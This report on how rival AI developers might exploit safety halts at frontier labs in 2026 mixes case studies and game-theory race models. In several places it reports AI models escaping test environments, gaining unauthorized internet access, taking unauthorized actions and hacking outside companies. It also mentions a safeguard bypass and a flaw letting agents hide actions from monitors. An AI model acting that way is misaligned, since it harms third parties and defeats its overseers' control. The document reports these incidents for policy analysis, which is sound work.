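# How allied governments could stop rivals from exploiting a halt at one AI developer

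## What a halted developer leaves open to its rivals

A handful of companies train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including the American companies Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google and xAI. A company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached is called a frontier developer. Its main input is compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Training produces a set of weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

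During 2026 some of these companies stopped or postponed parts of their work for safety reasons, and in June the US government ordered one of them to suspend access to two models. A halt is a stop to a developer's training, internal use or release of its most capable models, whether the developer chooses it or a government orders it. The halting government is the one in whose jurisdiction the developer operates.

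A halt at one company leaves the others free to carry on. A second lab is any rival, in the same country or elsewhere, that could take the halted developer's place. In trade and export controls, supplying what another party has stopped supplying is called backfilling, and the term also applies to AI development. If one company puts off a dangerous capability, another may produce it a few weeks later, and the company that held back will have fallen behind for nothing.

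### Kinds of halt

A developer can stop training a new model, stop using it inside the company, or stop releasing it to customers, and it loses something different in each case.

Anthropic chose a training halt in the autumn of 2026, delaying the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). It wanted at least six more weeks to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human values and intentions. It kept selling its current models and moved more than 100 technical employees from building capabilities to projects such as alignment. Outsiders find it hard to tell how much work such a halt stops. A commenter called Archimedes on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For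 Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would use the time and chips for their later training stages, as it might have done anyway.

A halt to internal use is less visible still. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described an experimental waiting period at Anthropic. After training any model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable successors. Even a two-week wait can matter, because AI now does a good part of that research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic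 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

A developer under a release halt can keep training models, so it may fall behind commercially without falling behind technically. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, and that this had "real commercial consequences".

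Anthropic chose the date of its own training delay and can extend or end it, but it had no such choice on 12 June 2026. *Grounded*, a newsletter account of that day, reports that a US Commerce Department directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5. The directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. Anthropic could not guarantee that it would exclude only those people, so it switched both models off for everyone. By 9:59 p.m., customers' software was getting error messages that pointed to an older Claude model. An ordered halt can therefore reach customers within five hours and affect more people than the order covers.

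Voluntary halts have the opposite weakness, since nobody else can rely on them. Fortune (2026) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, on that summer's training pauses; he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it. Amodei favours pacing, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

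### What a rival can take

A halted developer first risks losing its technical lead, the number of weeks or months by which its models are ahead of a rival's. Among the top developers, that lead can disappear quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index, on which the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 144.6 on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 sixteen days later, though the margins of error overlap. At 14 points a year, a developer that halts for 12 weeks gives up a little over 3 points of progress, more than the 2.5-point gap between those two models.

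Customers can also move fast, since substitutes are already on sale for plenty of everyday work. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up that runs other companies' workflows with AI agents, moved most of its work to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax and cut its bill from $1 million a month to $100,000, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). The same article describes a test in which seven models built an online coffee shop from identical instructions, and most of the sites worked fully. The job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $4.35 with OpenAI's budget model.

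But Polsia left over price, and its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem. A halt gives customers a different reason to leave, and the strength of that reason depends on the kind of halt. If a developer delays training, its customers still have the existing product and start to look elsewhere only when a rival sells something better. If a government pulls a model from service, customers must switch that day, perhaps to an older model from the same company. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that revenue lost by American labs in a slowdown would not necessarily go to Chinese ones.

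Rivals could also take over a halted developer's chips and cloud contracts. Developers rent much of their compute, and a data centre operator that loses one tenant looks for another. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that data centres in Asia had spare capacity when the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. A halted developer that keeps paying for its contracts can use the chips for safety research, but if it lets the contracts lapse, it may not get them back. Spare chips would be worth most to a Chinese rival, because American companies have roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a US Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant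 controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

The evidence that a halted developer would lose staff to rivals is thin, and some of it suggests otherwise. Researchers who joined a company to build the next model may leave if it stops building, and rivals would want to hire them. But Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits chose it because of some responsible practice, and that rivals took an interest in the practice once candidates told them so. He has an interest in believing this, but a halt that employees respect could still persuade some of them to stay, particularly if they have other work to do.

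Investment is the last of the five. Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars when their leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, and that AI shares fell that week. Anthropic went ahead with its sale in November and raised $81 billion. Its shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day it announced the training delay, eleven days after its market debut. This is some evidence that investors won't punish every halt, though it reflects only one day's trading and the announcement was part of a long essay that covered much else.

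### Who the second lab could be

A halted American developer's closest rivals are other American companies. Amodei says the country's frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so he calls a six-week delay very substantial. On one widely used index in late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Tom's Hardware places OpenAI, Google and Meta between them.

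Allied countries have fewer candidates. The French company Mistral released its Medium 3 model in May 2025, and the model scored 134.9 in a table from Epoch AI. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 136.6 in September 2024, which put Mistral almost eight months behind at the time, though this estimate is old and has a wide margin of error. The same table lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as both American and British, so a second lab may answer to more than one government.

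Most estimates put Chinese models six to nine months behind American ones, though they don't all measure the same thing. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that, on cyber capabilities alone, the best model with freely downloadable weights, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, scores where closed models did six to seven months earlier. According to Tom's Hardware, chip restrictions could stretch the gap to nine months. Amodei says the gap is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

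Some estimates are lower. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a reprint from *The Economist*, gives three to six months. A separate comparison by Epoch AI puts the best downloadable models only four months behind closed ones since January 2026. But the average gap is 8 index points, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year, so the choice of method can change the estimate by about three months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a performance gap of around 3 per cent, which is not a measure of time. All comparisons by release date miss the models that American companies keep in-house for months, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead.

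### A case with four developers

In a hypothetical case, Developer A leads B, in the same country, by 8 weeks; C, in an allied country, by 20 weeks; and D, in China, by 39 weeks. All four advance at equal speed. A then halts training for 12 weeks and makes no progress in that time, while the others continue at the same speed.

A's lead over any rival after the halt equals its lead at the start minus the halt's length. For B, that is 8 − 12 = −4, so A is now behind B.

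| Developer | Where | Before A's halt | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Halting country | In the lead | 4 weeks behind B |
| B | Halting country | 8 weeks behind A | 4 weeks ahead of A |
| C | Allied country | 20 weeks behind A | 8 weeks behind A |
| D | China | 39 weeks behind A | 27 weeks behind A |

B draws level with A at the end of week 8 and leads from then on. A does not catch up after it restarts, because the two developers move at the same speed and B's 4-week lead does not shrink. C and D have gained on A but are still behind it.

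The halt has set A back 12 weeks but shrunk the country's lead over China by only 8. A used to be 39 weeks ahead of D, and B, now the country's best developer, is 31 weeks ahead. The national lead would shrink no further if A stayed halted for a year, because B and D move at the same pace.

The gaps for B and D are within Amodei's ranges, and D's is towards the upper end of the published estimates. C is closer to the frontier than Mistral was in 2025, so the allied competitor in this case is stronger than Mistral's record supports.

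The assumption that developers advance at equal speed is the most doubtful. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, mainly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that America's compute advantage alone should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts this by about six and a half months. If the models they learn from stopped improving, Chinese developers would probably slow down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask what the gap would be during a slowdown, and treat today's gap as a poor guide to it, in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. If only A is halted, D would slow down less, because it can keep learning from B's models.

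The effect also depends on the kind of halt. If A had kept training and only withheld its new models from sale, it would still be 8 weeks ahead in the laboratory after 12 weeks, but B's products on the market would still have overtaken A's.

### Why the prospect discourages halts

A's managers can calculate in advance that a 6-week halt would leave them 2 weeks ahead of B, and that a 12-week halt would put them behind B and lose them whatever customers, staff and capital go with first place. They also know that B's managers can make the same calculation. Martin describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other won't exploit it.

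Concern for safety, like money, can discourage a developer from halting. RogerDearnaley, another reader of StanislavKrym's post, illustrated this with numbers. Suppose a developer thinks that fast development has about an 80 per cent chance of going well in its own hands and 60 per cent in anyone else's. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet, because it hands the work to people the developer trusts less. The argument assumes that a rival would actually take over, and it is flattering to whoever makes it, since every developer may rate itself the safest. It also ignores the chance that rivals would halt too. But a developer that sincerely holds those beliefs will be slow to halt, and will be slower still if it thinks the technology is more dangerous in other hands.

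If a government halts A because A's next model looks dangerous, B will take 8 weeks to reach the point where A stopped. Unless B has better safeguards, a 12-week order will have gained the government only 8 weeks of safety and made B the country's leading developer. Martin also cites a projection that AI investment could come to as much as 2.5 per cent of US output in 2027, so harm to these companies would spread to the wider economy.

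China is the main rival. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted by 80,000 Hours. Anthropic has also written that democracies must lead in AI and that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in model quality. By Sacks's reckoning, the 8 weeks lost in the hypothetical case are a serious setback. ChinaTalk disagrees, arguing that the United States could slow down and probably keep its lead because Chinese developers would have less to learn from.

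Developers sometimes delay despite these fears, as Anthropic did for six weeks. The fears grow as the halt gets longer and the nearest rival gets closer. If B had to halt for the same 12 weeks, A would keep its 8-week lead and have much less to fear at home. The country would then be 27 weeks ahead of D instead of 31.

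## What rivals did when developers held back in 2026

In the hypothetical case, Developer B overtook A without working any faster. A real rival might do the same, or it might speed up because it sees a chance to get ahead. A government has to know which is happening, because a rule against rushing would not affect a rival that keeps its usual pace.

A rival can fill a gap without knowing it exists. Anthropic withheld its first version of Claude in 2022 because it was afraid of starting an arms race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and may not have known what Anthropic was holding back. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that Amodei later told a podcast that Anthropic felt free to release a model once "someone else did". He thought the world had probably gained a few months.

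### Signs that a rival is filling a gap

The effect of a halt on a rival's pace is the difference between what the rival did during the halt and what it would have done anyway. Suppose it releases four models in seven weeks. The halt might explain any releases the rival had not already planned, so if it had planned all four, the halt changed nothing. Outsiders can count the releases, but they have to guess at the plans, usually from the rival's earlier pace.

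If a company releases a model two days after hearing of a halt, it must have trained the model beforehand, and the training can't have been a reaction to the halt. The company might still have launched the finished model early because of the halt, so dates are better evidence about training than about launches.

Customers who leave because of a halt should start leaving when it begins, and some should come back when it ends. If they were already leaving months earlier, they had another reason. Staff changing employers and data centres changing tenants would be further signs of the halt's effect, though companies seldom publish either.

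### Anthropic keeps Mythos from the public

By February 2026 Anthropic had trained a model in its Mythos class. It let a few partners use the model to strengthen cyber defences but withheld it from everyone else until June because its safeguards against hacking were not ready. These details come from a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), on an October X post by Amodei, Anthropic's CEO. He was answering a critic who had accused Anthropic of wanting only to win the race to superintelligence. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same four-month delay and Amodei's claim that Anthropic had turned away firms under Chinese control.

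Amodei had a reason to stress the delay's downsides, but the delay was public long before October. In April, Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies, so they could improve their defences first (News Anyway, *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks*, 2026). Unless word had leaked earlier, rivals had from April to June to react.

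The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model at the end of April, too soon after Anthropic announced Mythos to have trained it in response. Chinese models were already gaining. They overtook American ones around 19 March on OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models, and have led almost every day since, according to JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026), which attributes the lead to a run of new Chinese models at low prices. That lead began before Anthropic announced Mythos, so Anthropic's customers could hardly have been leaving because they couldn't get the model.

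Anthropic probably lost ground. Amodei wrote that it had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in the techtrenches.dev blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. Rivals could have caused all of that loss without speeding up. Because the halt applied only to release, at least part of the loss was commercial rather than technical.

### The June export order

This time the government made the decision, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the export order of 12 June that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) traced the order to a phone call with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, and called it the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the concern to be a method of getting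 past Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what the method had got Fable 5 to do.

The government allowed certain American organisations to use Mythos 5 again from 28 June and lifted the controls two days later, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on how it releases models and report malicious use. Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after switching it off. It restored access to Mythos 5 only for vetted American organisations.

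According to an argument Willison (2026) posted on 26 June, developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that window lasts four months, the nineteen-day suspension used up nearly a sixth of it.

OpenAI was well placed to profit from the halt because it had GPT-5.6 ready to launch. But it delayed the full launch at the US government's request and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners, as Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the need for safety testing but complained about "the government picking the customers". Because the government was temporarily holding back the halted developer's nearest rival too, we can infer little from June about what OpenAI would have done without the request.

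Customers seem to have stayed, though there is little data. Vercel, whose gateway lets software switch easily between AI providers, publishes monthly figures on what its users spend. Anthropic took more than 60 per cent of that spending in every month from December 2025 to July 2026, including June, and 65.1 per cent in July, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* (2026). Its July share should have been lower if many customers had left for good. However, monthly totals can hide a short dip, and Anthropic's other models stayed on sale throughout.

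JDN's figures show no sign that Mistral gained customers in Europe from the order, though the company might have expected to, since the order was aimed at foreigners. Over twelve months, Mistral handled about 0.6 per cent of the text processed through OpenRouter and never reached a monthly top five.

DeepSeek's rise began before Anthropic switched anything off, though it may have gained some extra customers from the suspension. It became the most used developer on OpenRouter in June, which JDN attributes to the release of V4 two months earlier. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax*, which covers the weeks up to 15 June, dates the Chinese lead in usage to the start of the year and attributes it to lower prices.

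### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

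Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI confirmed in September that the pause "did not halt all research", though it had admitted to "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the burden will outlast the pause, because new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute needed for the work it covers. A rival without such monitoring could use that compute to build better models.

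Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest rivals, also slowed down that summer rather than simply exploiting OpenAI's pause. After Claude took unauthorised actions in tests, the company paused some training, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and temporarily stopped developing new product features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

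OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Two days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after pausing them in September, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not announce the restart until 23 October, so a rival could have believed for up to 33 days that OpenAI was paused.

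GPT-6.1 Astra did not go on sale when training restarted, but OpenAI had other models to offer. In November, *Gemini 4 Neon*, an article in Punto Informatico, compared Google's newest model with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol.

By then Google had released a family of models. The first, Gemini 4 Argon, appeared around 1 October, just as OpenAI was restarting. Google gave it only to a limited number of organisations, so most customers who had been waiting for GPT-6.1 Astra could not have switched to it. Google then released Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon for general use. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counts four models in roughly seven weeks, a pace that raises the suspicion that Google saw an opportunity in OpenAI's halt.

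### Anthropic's delay until January

Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run was still under way on 1 December. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company made the decision alone, and that Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company also postponed the launch of some models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and put off the full internal use of one advanced model. Research continued on a smaller scale.

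TVN24's *Anthropic wstrzymuje premiery nowych modeli AI* reported that Amodei described the postponed launches as costly delays. Anthropic still released two new products, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Nine days later Google released Neon, which scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, third overall, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*.

Customers then quickly shifted spending to Google. At the end of October, Google was getting about a quarter of the money that OpenRouter's users spent on Google and Anthropic models, according to Boursorama's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026). On the last Sunday of November, its share was 51.5 per cent, up more than 10 percentage points in a week, according to 中财网's *Gemini模型表现突出 谷歌AI支出反超Anthropic* (2026).

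The training delay had taken nothing off the market, and Anthropic's flagship was less than three weeks old. The delay therefore probably explains little of Google's gain, although a rival winning customers within weeks of a slowdown looks like backfilling. OpenRouter's head of insights credited Gemini's performance on complex coding tasks and said price played only a limited role, although Boursorama puts Neon's prices 25 per cent below those of Claude Opus 5.5. The postponed launches may have helped Google a little, since Anthropic might otherwise have had something newer to offer.

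The shift was also confined to one service, OpenRouter. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) cautions that spending there does not measure the industry's total revenue. Boursorama cites figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures showing that Anthropic still took 55 per cent of large companies' spending on access to models, and Google 9 per cent. If Anthropic loses customers because of the training delay, it will probably lose them later in 2027, when the model it should have started training in November comes out late.

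### Planned releases and hurried ones

The time between each halt and the release that followed it gives some idea of what a rival could have changed.

| Release | Date in 2026 | Halt that it might have exploited | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | Late April | Limited release of Mythos, announced in April | Under 4 weeks |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | OpenAI's training pause, begun on 20 September | 2 days |
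| Gemini 4 Argon | About 1 October | Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September | About 3 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September | 6 weeks |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | Anthropic's training delay, disclosed on 26 October | 23 days |

None of these gaps is long enough to plan, train and test a frontier model from scratch, which usually takes months. The rivals must have started work on their models before they heard of each halt. Six weeks, or even three, might be enough to speed up the last stages of testing or bring a launch forward.

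Google's four models also look like parts of one plan. Google describes Carbon as the model for its hardest projects and Hydrogen as the one for quick everyday tasks, with Neon in between. A company would probably design such a range together, well before September. Google could still have released the models sooner than planned, but only Google knows its original release dates.

To see whether a halt makes rivals move faster, one would ideally compare two similar rivals, only one of which knew about the halt. That comparison is hard to make because there are only a handful of frontier developers, they watch each other closely, and most of them had trouble of their own in the same months. KTVU's list of incidents includes Meta's disclosure on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a security test. On 18 September, Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies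 in May.

Meta and Google therefore had reasons to be careful when their competitors were slowing down. If a company is tempted to speed up but also worried enough to hold back, its release dates may look normal. The same problem affects the rest of the year, when the government restrained OpenAI in June and Anthropic restrained itself over the summer. A long halt at one company, while its rivals were free to act and had no safety problems of their own, would be a much better test, but none occurred in 2026.

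### Staff and chips

There is no public evidence that a rival hired people away because of any of these halts. Anthropic gave its staff safety and security work during both of its slowdowns. Mathur says it had already moved dozens of employees, mainly from the teams that train and run models, before it reassigned the more than 100 in the autumn. Competitors would most like to hire people from those teams, so departures over the coming months would be worth watching.

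Evidence on chip contracts is almost as scarce. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute, News Anyway reports, citing coverage of SpaceX's share prospectus. At that rate, rent over a six-week delay comes to about $1.7 billion, a rough indication of what a halted developer would pay to keep its chips. SpaceX also owns xAI, which could use the chips if Anthropic gave up the contract. There is no sign that Anthropic has given up any capacity. It has instead set up restricted clusters for its most sensitive models.

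### Checking a self-declared delay

Anyone with a Fable 5 account could confirm the June suspension, because the model stopped working. A delay in training is harder to check. As techtrenches.dev objects, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment work is good enough to begin. Embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with employee-like access, could in principle check such dates.

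The best evidence that Anthropic changed its schedule is the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic told investors there that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights better against theft. The statement appeared among the risk factors, with a warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

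Even techtrenches.dev believes the delay is real, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks legal trouble. Anthropic also disclosed the delay before November began, so it was not describing an already missed start date as caution. But the prospectus can't show whether the November date was realistic, or whether the company would have been ready to train by then.

The jump in Anthropic's shares on 30 November, when Amodei publicised the delay in an essay, is weak evidence that investors approved of the delay. The index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy it. techtrenches.dev could not tell how much of the rise was due to the essay.

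Earlier in 2026, OpenAI let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine part of its safety work in a pilot review of its internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had since repaired every flaw affecting the safeguards it used. The two organisations had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI restarted training.

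## Why a rival speeds up or holds back

Release dates could not show why rivals kept going in 2026. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, suggests that it is more useful to ask whether a rival would still race if it knew for certain that the other developer had stopped.

### Two games that look alike

Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to race or hold back. The tables give A's payoff first and B's second, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer most wants to race while the other holds back.

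| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing gives A one point more than holding back, whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both held back. Better information won't change this, because A would race even if it knew that B had stopped. Enforcing a penalty of more than 1 point for racing would change it, because holding back would then be the better choice whatever the other side did. If a breach has only an even chance of being detected, the penalty must be more than 2 points.

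In an assurance game, the 3 and the 4 change places.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does best if both developers hold back, perhaps because it fears an accident more than it wants first place. But if B races, A will race too. The two can get stuck racing or settle into holding back, depending on what each expects of the other. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability p. Holding back is worth 4 to A if B also holds back and 1 if B races, which averages 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p. Racing is worth 3 if B holds back and 2 if B races, which averages 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better for A when p is above 50 per cent, and credible information about B can raise p above that level.

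The threshold depends on how badly A would suffer if it held back alone. If that outcome were worth −2 instead of 1, A would hold back only if it were more than 80 per cent sure that B would too.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), like Martin, says the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that view of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks. It argues that people overestimate the gains from racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If this is right, some developers have misjudged their own payoffs.

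Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to each other in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but built up a risk to the player who made them, with a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers concluded that a taste for risk, the opponent's behaviour, early momentum and fear of falling behind could all lead to unsafe choices. But players endangered only themselves, whereas an AI disaster could also hurt rivals and bystanders.

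A government that can punish racing doesn't have to work out which game its developers are playing, because the penalty of more than 1 point works in both tables. Information works only in the assurance game, so the distinction between the games matters most when a government has no power to punish.

### How a race erodes precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which developers can trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That team's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

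Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival succeed is worth s × e. But with n teams, the team would have won anyway in one case in n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), which makes the chance of disaster 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

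The paper also gives formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, the three formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

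More enmity between teams raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and when skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

More knowledge usually increases the risk as well, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has reason to take fewer precautions. When all capabilities are known, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.5, the leader takes only half of full precautions.

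That formula gives a government a safety reason to restrain the second lab. In the hypothetical case, A's halt turned its 8-week lead over B into a 4-week lead for B. Because B's lead is half as large as A's was, under the model B would take half the precautions, unless even the smaller lead is enough for full safety. Halting B as well would preserve A's larger lead and the greater caution it allows.

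The model describes one race with one prize, in which only the winner can cause a disaster. But in 2026, AI models from several companies broke into outside systems within a few months.

### Luck and publicity

A small lead doesn't always decide a race, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model to include luck, for a race between two states. Its term for how much a small lead matters is "decisiveness", or m. A state that leads by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)). With a lead of 0.1, its chance of winning is 52 per cent if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 10 and 99 per cent if m is 50.

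A more decisive race makes cutting corners more tempting and, in most of the results, raises the risk. In the main simulation, a race in which both states' capabilities are public is riskier than a secretive one only when decisiveness (m) is above 6. Below that, the public race is safer, partly because a state that can see it is far behind competes less.

The authors use four historical cases to illustrate both effects, though four are too few to test the model. In 1957 the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without proving that it had them. The United States believed it was far behind and built missiles in a hurry; by 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible information might have prevented that race. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, also in 1957, did prove Soviet progress, but it made the Americans speed up because they were close enough to respond. They launched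 their own satellite four months later.

When the losing state's tests can also cause a disaster, both states invest less in safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its investment. This case seems closer to AI development, where every frontier developer runs risky models.

People disagree about whether winning the AI race would bring a lasting advantage. If AI soon automates AI research, whoever gets there first might gain a permanent lead, so being even a few weeks ahead could be decisive. So far, the commercial race looks less decisive, because several companies sell comparable models and the leader keeps changing.

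Publicity can be dangerous even though information is the remedy in the assurance game, because the two involve different kinds of information. A needs to know that B has stopped, but not how good B's models are. A regulator could confirm B's halt to A and keep B's test results to itself.

### When a rival that is behind takes risks

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when a laggard uses a technology before anyone understands its dangers. Two players learn more about the technology over time, partly by luck. In each round, a player can use what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. A more powerful version gives a player a better chance of winning, but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both players.

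A rival that is behind waits if it has little chance of winning or doesn't much mind losing. It is dangerous when it dreads losing and its technology is just good enough to win. Stafford and colleagues compare such a rival to a runner who is slightly too far behind to win fairly and is therefore tempted to take a shortcut. If the rival catches up, the risk can fall, because it can then compete with a safer version of the technology.

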